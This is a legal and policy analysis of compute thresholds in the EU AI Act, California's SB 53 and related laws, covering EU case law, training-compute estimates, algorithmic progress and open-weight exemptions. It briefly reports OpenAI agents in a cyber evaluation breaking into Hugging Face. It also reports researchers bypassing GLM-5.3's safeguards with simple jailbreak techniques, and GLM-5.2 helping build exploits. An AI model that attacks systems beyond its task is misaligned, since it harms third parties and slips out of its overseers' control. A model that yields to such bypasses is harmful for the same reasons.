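Only the Court of Justice can declare EU legislation invalid, so a national judge who doubts the AI Act's validity must refer the question to it. The steel companies in *Arcelor* reached the court this way. This route is less promising for AI developers because the Commission, not national authorities, enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models. A private dispute could still raise the question of validity, for example if a customer refused to pay for a model because its developer had skipped safety tests that the Act required. If a developer could clearly have challenged a Commission decision directly but missed the deadline, it normally can't contest that decision in a national court.

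No challenge to the Act's thresholds appears to be pending as of early December 2026. A company could contest any formal decision the Commission takes against it over lab incidents like those covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026).

Suing takes a long time and does not suspend the developer's duties. The Commission designated Amazon's store in April 2023, and the General Court ruled on Amazon's challenge in November 2025. In the meantime, Amazon obtained an order delaying its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the order, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

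### ByteDance and the gatekeeper figures

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. The law presumes that a company meets these conditions if it passes certain figures:

- at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states;
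- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- those user numbers in each of the last three years.

TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. Its owner, ByteDance, was the only gatekeeper below the turnover threshold, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*. The Commission relied on ByteDance's market value instead.

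In the EU General Court's *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds for gatekeepers and did not argue that they were illegal. It argued that the Commission had wrongly rejected its evidence that it was nonetheless not a gatekeeper. The judges agreed that TikTok had been a challenger to Meta and Alphabet in 2018, but thought it had since consolidated its position. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU* reports that they also rejected a claim of unequal treatment. The judgment is therefore more useful to a developer that wants to rebut a presumption than to one that wants to show the presumption is unlawful.

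The General Court required arguments that called the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, and on October 15, 2026, an Advocate General advising the court recommended upholding that standard and dismissing the appeal. The Advocate General wrote that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" (quoted in Schrepel (2026), *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). If a company provides such arguments, the Commission must open an investigation, but the company has to submit all its evidence with its notification. The Court of Justice does not have to follow the opinion, which covers only part of the appeal.

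In June 2026, Meta became the first company to overturn a gatekeeper designation, according to Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The General Court annulled the designation only for Meta's Marketplace service. The law firm De Bandt concludes that the judgment confirms how hard the presumptions are to rebut, while stressing the procedural safeguards that bind the Commission. A company may therefore have a better chance of showing that the Commission handled its case badly than of rebutting a presumption based on its figures.

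### Zalando, Amazon and the 45 million threshold

Zalando and Amazon directly challenged the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, which represents 10 percent of the EU's population. A platform above the threshold cannot escape the extra duties by showing that it is harmless, and the Commission cannot apply them to a platform below it.

Zalando, which sells its own clothes alongside those of other sellers, claimed that only about 30 million of its users counted, while the Commission counted more than 83 million. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because there was no way to separate the users who had seen other sellers' information from those who had not. An AI developer should therefore keep records that separate the computing used for each model. The court also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality,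 according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In *Amazon*, the judges addressed those last two arguments in more detail. On proportionality, they accepted that the extra duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to run a business, but asked only whether the threshold was manifestly inappropriate. Amazon argued that online marketplaces did not create the risks the law targeted. The judges pointed out that Amazon's own terms prohibited illegal and political advertisements, which suggested that such content could appear on its store.

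Amazon also argued that lawmakers could have used qualitative criteria or a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act. It said the extra work would have been manageable because few platforms are that large. When preparing the law, the Commission had concluded that qualitative criteria would make designation slower, costlier and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute the delay and cost, and the judges accepted them as reasons for using a single number.

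Amazon argued that the extra duties breached equal treatment partly because they did not cover small marketplaces, where it said illegal products were more common. The judges did not decide whether illegal products were more common there. They reasoned that a marketplace with 45 million users can expose far more people to illegal products, so its risks differ in scale. Even if Amazon had policed its store well so far, that didn't rule out future harm. Under the test they applied, a distinction breaches equal treatment only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate.

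The judges also accepted the exemption for retailers that sell only their own goods. Such a retailer knows what it publishes, whereas several million sellers use Amazon's store.

Both companies have appealed to the Court of Justice, and the Commission has filed its own appeal in Amazon's case. Peers listed all three appeals as pending on October 18, 2026. That month the General Court rejected a similar challenge by Technius, which runs the adult site Stripchat. The subject headings in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) include equal treatment and the legality of the threshold. They also indicate that the company kept its right to a ruling even though the Commission had withdrawn the designation. A developer's case may therefore continue if the Commission withdraws the contested decision.

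The AI Act's threshold is more flexible than the one the General Court upheld:

| Law | Main figure | Can a company rebut it? | Can the Commission cover those below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, plus user numbers | Yes, exceptionally | Yes, after an investigation |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | No | No |
| AI Act | 10^25 operations | Yes, exceptionally | Yes, by designation |

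### Arguing over the 10^25 presumption

Suppose Companies A and B from the earlier example each used a tenth as much computing, so A's model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations and B's took 0.9 × 10^25. The models are equally capable. A tries to rebut the presumption, the Commission rejects its arguments, and A sues.

A would argue that the Act itself makes capability the basis for comparing companies. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On A's argument, the two companies are in comparable situations if B's model can do everything A's can. A would also try to distinguish *Amazon* by arguing that the number of people who use a platform directly affects how many it can harm, while training compute only suggests what a model can do.

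The Commission would reply that it need only show that the threshold is a reasonable approximation across the whole market, not justify the difference between two particular models. Whether it is depends partly on technical evidence about how capable smaller models are. The Commission would also cite *Amazon* to argue that a simple number is useful because assessing every model case by case would take much longer.

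The Commission could also answer that the Act does not exempt B, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25. A's complaint would then be that the Commission has not acted against B. That is a weak basis for A to escape its own duties, since EU courts have long held that nobody can rely on an unlawful favour to someone else. A would have a better argument if independent scientists had repeatedly warned the Commission about models like B's and it had never designated one.

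The right to rebut the presumption mainly helps the Commission on proportionality. Amazon asked for such a right, and the judges held that lawmakers did not have to grant one. The AI Act grants one anyway, so A cannot easily argue that the Act automatically burdens harmless models.

A could answer that the right is of little practical use. Like the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and accepts them only in exceptional cases. If the Court of Justice adopts the Advocate General's view and later applies it to AI, A would have to submit all its evidence with its notification. But a developer may have to notify the Commission during training, before it has a finished model to test.

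Under the Digital Markets Act, arguments must "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. The AI Act omits that word, so A could ask for a lower standard of proof. The Commission would point out that A must still "demonstrate" that its model does not present systemic risks.

The Commission must also update the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect technical progress, including more efficient algorithms and hardware, though the Parliament and the Council can block a change. The Commission's power to update the figure helps the EU meet the condition in *Arcelor* that lawmakers regularly review a law that covers only part of a problem. New tests of small models would not by themselves make the threshold unlawful, because judges would look at what lawmakers knew in 2024. But if the Commission left the figure unchanged for years while small models caught up with larger ones, A could argue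 that the EU no longer met that condition.

A might object to the updating power itself. The EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only the non-essential elements of a law, and A could argue that a threshold that determines who has the heaviest duties is essential. The Commission's reply seems stronger, because lawmakers themselves chose high-impact capabilities as the test, and the threshold is only a way of identifying models that probably have them.

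The Act's relief for open-source models would add little to A's case, because that relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer of a smaller closed model could complain that open rivals do less paperwork, but the Commission would answer that the information those rivals must publish serves much of the same purpose. An open-weight developer above the threshold might make the opposite complaint, that the Act treats different situations alike. Amazon made this kind of argument when it contrasted marketplaces with social networks, and lost because both could create the risks addressed by the law in that case.

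A's arguments also conflict. To rebut the presumption, A must show that its model does not present systemic risks, but to show that B's exclusion leaves a serious gap, it must argue that B's equally capable model does. A can plead the two arguments in the alternative. However, evidence that both models are harmless would suggest that the threshold is too low, not that it leaves out too much.

A's argument that the presumption is unlawful would probably fail, because the General Court upheld a more rigid threshold in *Amazon*, though the pending appeals could change that. A has a better chance of overturning the Commission's rejection of its arguments, for example by showing that officials ignored relevant test results. Winning that way would help A but leave the 10^25 figure in place for everyone else.

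### A member state's own AI rule

Anyone challenging a national law on frontier models would first argue that the AI Act already sets common rules and generally bars member states from adding restrictions it does not authorise. But the Act lets member states protect workers more strictly. If a member state banned private employers from monitoring staff with any model trained on more than 10^25 operations, a software company from another member state could challenge the ban as a restriction on its freedom to provide services.

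The government would have to satisfy the consistency requirement that Austria failed in *Hartlauer*, without the leeway that EU lawmakers get. It would struggle to explain why it exempted public employers if its aim was to protect workers' privacy. It would also struggle to justify the compute threshold, because a much smaller model can read employees' messages or track their hours. Copying the figure from the AI Act would not help much, since EU lawmakers chose it as a sign of systemic risk, not of harm to workers.

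The company would also have an easier route to court than a developer attacking the AI Act. It could wait until a national authority enforced the ban and then raise the inconsistency as a defence. A national judge can refuse to apply the national rule, with or without first asking the Court of Justice for guidance.

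## Measure whether models below a compute threshold pose comparable risk

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some that used considerably less computing. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

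Until then, a company attacking SB 53 for leaving out capable models had mostly predictions to cite, such as Newsom's veto message. McCandlish was describing models that people already use, and a state could not easily dismiss him as someone trying to escape regulation. But capable models aren't necessarily dangerous, and the existence of a few below the threshold doesn't show that models below it account for much of the danger.

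SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes training after the initial run. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models, having taken more compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that it took around 10^27 operations. A single model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer. But the law's framework duty covers only frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to apply its framework to a Claude model below the threshold, however capable.

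### Estimating a model's training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) credits to two papers from 2020 and 2022, needs a refinement for many current models. A "mixture-of-experts" model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts only the active parameters:

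training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming 6 operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and about 3 percent of the American one.

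Its 2026 successor is much closer to the EU threshold. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24, 3 percent below the threshold of 10^25. That covers only the initial training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models and merged their skills into one model, so the total may well exceed the threshold. Someone who mistakenly counted all 1.6 trillion parameters would get 3.2 × 10^26 and conclude that American law covered the model.

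Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built the larger *Kimi K3* (2026), which uses 104 billion parameters per token. Its training would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Moonshot used to train its predecessor, *Kimi K2* (2025). Reaching 10^26 would take about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as were used for V4-Pro. K3 is therefore probably above the EU threshold and below the American one.

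Computing used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model generates many practice answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from some of them at about six. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Divergent Paths* (2026) attributed 89 percent of the computing to generating answers, partly because the training method discards many of them. A developer that counted only the learning step would report about a ninth of the total. SB 53 includes computing used for reinforcement learning, which most naturally means both steps, but the text isn't explicit.

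When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, outsiders often have to estimate it from test scores. The research group Epoch AI checked this method on models whose training compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2 in either direction. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A challenger trying to prove that a rival's model falls just below a threshold will need the rival's records or a public admission like McCandlish's.

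### How a smaller model can match a larger one

Developers can improve the training method or the data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of computing to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Moonshot reports that K3's design, data and training methods made it about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up than K2. DeepSeek's next small model matched V4-Pro in the company's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), although it uses at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer model took about a third as much computing to train.

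Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to build a capable model with less computing. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing used to train the teacher. This saves computing only for someone who already has the teacher. A law that counts only the student model's training will treat it as a small model, so New York's removal of distillation from its definition matters.

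A developer can also let a finished model use more computing on each answer. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train by the same formula, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. When DeepSeek let it use more computing per answer, it did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but still did worse on factual knowledge and the most complex autonomous tasks. A state worried about biological weapons could point to the difference in knowledge, while a challenger to a law about cyberattacks would emphasise the reasoning scores.

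*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that none of their thresholds counts compute used after training. It also summarises earlier work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who identified other ways to build a powerful model below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a small one.

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

If better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, the time until that ability needs only a tenth as much is

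years = 1 ÷ log10(r).

At a threefold reduction each year, for example, an ability that first required 10^26 operations would require 10^25 about 2.1 years later.

Estimates of r vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, put it at about 1.6 with data and model size held constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 and a range of 1 to 50. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho guessed 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found 16 to 60 depending on how the data are averaged.

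| Source | Yearly reduction in training compute for the same ability | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 3.3 years to 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (central figure) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (best guess) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 10 to 7 months |

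These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach excluded gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI measured how fast the compute needed to match a capability level falls once another developer has reached it. That catch-up rate is the most relevant to a legal threshold, because challengers usually complain that a smaller model now matches the largest earlier ones.

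All the estimates rest on thin evidence, which Ho calls "pretty shoddy" because developers publish little about their training and models can be tuned to do well on the tests. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations in early 2025 would have needed only 10^25 by early 2026. If the compute needed halves each year, the same drop would take until mid-2028. A legislature that sets a compute threshold in statute and doesn't review it for five years would be relying on one of the lowest estimates of how fast the compute needed falls.

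A state's expert could respond with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes most of the measured gains to improvements that work better at larger scales. If that is right, small models benefit less than the averages suggest and will catch up more slowly. A challenger would point out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and that the results depend on extrapolating to 10^23, still a thousandth of the American threshold.

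Falling prices don't show that a compute threshold is outdated. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but this is the price of running a model, not training one, and it reflects market forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about a third less after a year, but it still takes 10^26 operations, so a law with a compute threshold still covers it. A threshold set in dollars, like the $100 million in SB 1047, can stop covering the same run because chips became cheaper.

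### How many models are above each threshold

A compute threshold can also cover too many models as it ages. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so models above a fixed threshold become more common.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. The first known model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

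McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may have grown more slowly than in Epoch AI's middle projection, which assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. In February 2026 Ho had already observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If developers keep improving their models without using much more training compute, the American threshold could leave out a growing share of capable models.

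Lowering the threshold is already politically difficult. In October the former White House AI czar David Sacks attacked a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it would classify models above 10^25 as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". GovAI's forecast gives his claim some support, but one large company can account for many models, and Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers.

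### Whether compute was ever a good measure of danger

In the standard defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy and said regulators should not use it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs.

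*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves a rough guide to the harm it will cause. A model may be more capable than its training compute suggests, and two equally capable models may carry different risks because one has better safeguards or fewer users.

In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker was more critical of fixed thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues, who broadly supported thresholds, agreed with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as an initial filter.

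In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written to the experts advising Newsom, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) defended thresholds in more practical terms. They wrote that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, like a 65 mph speed limit, and that governments set them anyway. They added that when two models use the same amount of compute per answer, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. But they also warned that a law may soon stop covering the models it was meant for if it has no way to update its threshold.

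The 2026 evidence supports Hooker's prediction about fixed thresholds more than her opponents' confidence in the correlation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses initial training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Compute still seems to matter, though. McCandlish himself still calls it an important foundation of AI research, and if Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is correct, one of the most advanced models of 2026 also had one of the largest training runs.

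There is also no obvious replacement for a compute threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers pace themselves partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses any gains from reinforcement learning. A law based on pretraining loss would therefore have a gap too, and a challenger who claims that the state ignored a better measure will have to identify it.

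### Evidence about dangerous abilities

xAI has the best comparison for a challenge to SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which puts it well above the threshold. Its successor, Grok 4, learned from more data in its initial training than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and a title in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* states that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 from below the American threshold. But the GPT-4.5 figure comes from test scores, and an error of the usual size would put that model at 1.4 × 10^26.

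Even a solid comparison of this kind would cover only general ability. Frontier laws are about catastrophic harm, so xAI would also need evidence that the exempt model gives comparable help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that techniques such as compression and outside software tools are spreading dangerous capabilities to models that run on consumer devices. It found that the harmful campaigns it studied needed relatively little computing. That finding supports a challenge to a law against those kinds of harm, but it is much weaker evidence against SB 53, which addresses only far more destructive incidents.

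A real incident would be more persuasive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. If so, a challenger could show that an exempt model had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, which is close to the conduct SB 53 describes, though the damage was far below the law's minimum. But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. A court would want OpenAI's figures before accepting that the model was below the threshold.

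The state could bring evidence that less capable models are safer for now. DeepSeek placed V4-Pro about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning, and in October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. A gap of several months supports starting with the frontier, but it is weak support for exempting other models indefinitely, since they may soon gain the abilities that prompted the law.

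### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that frontier laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. A legislature could select developers by their spending on AI research, for instance. McCandlish's disclosure makes this idea more attractive, because if Anthropic can advance the frontier with a fairly small training run, its staff, data and experiments may be a better guide to the danger than the size of any one run.

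A company-based rule could cover every Claude model, including those below the 10^26 threshold. It would also cover a company that has no model above the threshold but is spending heavily to build one. But it would miss a small firm that distils a powerful model cheaply. The government would also have to defend singling out a few companies by size, which was the problem in the newspaper tax cases.

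LawAI's lawyers preferred compute thresholds to company-level thresholds in April 2025 because compute was clear, measurable and closely related to risk. The claims that compute is clear and measurable still hold up better than the claim that it is closely related to risk. The FRONTIER Act combines compute and company-level thresholds, but it would miss a developer whose models all stay below 10^26.

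### What the evidence proves in court

Compute can be an imperfect proxy for risk without leaving a gap that defeats a law's aim. The state can concede that compute is sometimes a poor measure of a model's risk and ask how often, and by how much. Under rational-basis review, the state would not need to answer that question. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would probably have a good enough answer today, because the 10^26 threshold still appears to cover some of the most capable models.

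McCandlish's statement would damage California's case most under strict scrutiny. The state would have to show why a Claude model at the frontier needs no framework when a weaker model above the threshold does. Its best answer would be test results showing that the most dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, still appear mainly in the largest models. Heim and Koessler's correlation would not be enough, since it describes models in general and they recommend against relying on compute alone.

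To show that the gap is a serious defect, a challenger should run hazard tests, rather than general benchmarks, on exempt and covered models with the same tools and the same amount of thinking time. DeepSeek's results for V4-Flash show how much a model's thinking time can affect the comparison. The challenger should then estimate how many of the models that exceed a dangerous level of capability fall below the compute threshold, since one exempt model that matches Grok 4 would be only an edge case.

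The EU threshold is easier to defend on this evidence. At 10^25, it probably covers K3 and many of the Claude models that California's misses, and the Commission can designate a model like V4-Pro even if its training compute is slightly below the threshold. California's Department of Technology now has to consider a regulated company's statement that the state's threshold leaves out frontier models when it does its yearly review of SB 53's definitions. If the department recommends keeping 10^26 without addressing that statement, a challenger could cite the omission to argue that California has stopped checking whether its threshold still fits the danger.

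## Measure what open-weight and sector exemptions leave uncovered

Even a threshold that matched danger exactly would leave a gap if the law exempted open-weight models, universities or the armed forces. A state defending such an exemption needs to show that the exempt models carry less of the risk, that another rule already controls them, or that covering them would do more harm than good. It can't argue that danger is hard to measure, because the exemption exempts models that its own threshold would cover.

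The current frontier laws have no general exemption for open weights, so the evidence about open models matters mostly to legislators considering such an exemption.

### The case for and against exempting open weights

People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists these benefits and adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Outsiders can inspect a closed model only as far as its developer lets them.

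Open models also put pressure on prices. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla's examples include an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. The app is a good argument for openness, but a model small enough for a phone is far below 10^26 operations and needs no exemption from a law with that threshold.

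If publishing weights is protected speech, an exemption also lets the state avoid its hardest First Amendment dispute. That is a reason to exempt open developers from a ban on release, but it doesn't explain why they should be exempt from publishing a safety framework when closed developers must publish one.

The main argument against an open-weight exemption is that publishing weights is permanent. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer loses these options once it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can see them. A state worried about misuse therefore has more reason to require care before an open release than before a closed one.

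In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Given this example, a state would struggle to argue that testing before release is incompatible with open weights.

The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests with simple techniques that all failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had similar results with the previous version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests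 but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best factual defence of an open-weight exemption is that open models are less capable than the leading closed models. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well.

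*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model's weights were released the first public closed model with an equal or higher score on a general index came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lags longer.

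Other measurements of general ability give a longer lag than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated that 4-month average for the research group Epoch AI, using January to May 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, so a state defending an exemption should prefer tests with secret ones.

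In hacking, open models usually lag closed ones by more than Raschka's general figure. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. In July, AISI tested two older open models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

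Open models can catch up with closed ones in jumps. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and K3 in none. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

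| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
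| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the June model to the November weights |

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biology tasks too. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so a state that wants to exempt open models from a law on biological weapons would need its own tests.

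### What a lag of months proves on a given date

Suppose closed models first reach a dangerous ability on date T, and open models trail by L months. The exempt open models will then reach it at about T + L. Until then, the exemption leaves no gap for this danger, and the state can say that its duty on closed developers covers every model with the ability. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which gives the state another reason to start with closed models. After T + L, the exempt models also have the ability that worried the legislature, with weaker safeguards.

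A law can easily take longer to come into force than AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Adding AISI's lag gives a date between August and November. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ended in late August, and Fasano and colleagues say that model has strong abilities of the same kind. If a state had responded to Mythos Preview with a law that covered only closed models and took effect on January 1, 2027, an exempt model would already have had such abilities for about four months. Lee and Barry's longer lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, so the parties would argue about how close the two were.

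The lag also affects a company's newest model differently from its older ones. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached its score around June 9, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score by November 4 at the latest. Anthropic therefore had to wait at most 148 days before it could name an open model as capable as Fable 5. But the state can still point out that no open model matches Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on the index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

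A challenger with no comparable open model to cite when it sues may have several by the time of an appeal, and should then ask to add the new evidence. In xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal ten months after the company asked for an injunction in January 2026. In a challenge to EU legislation, newer models would mainly help show that lawmakers had failed to review the exemption.

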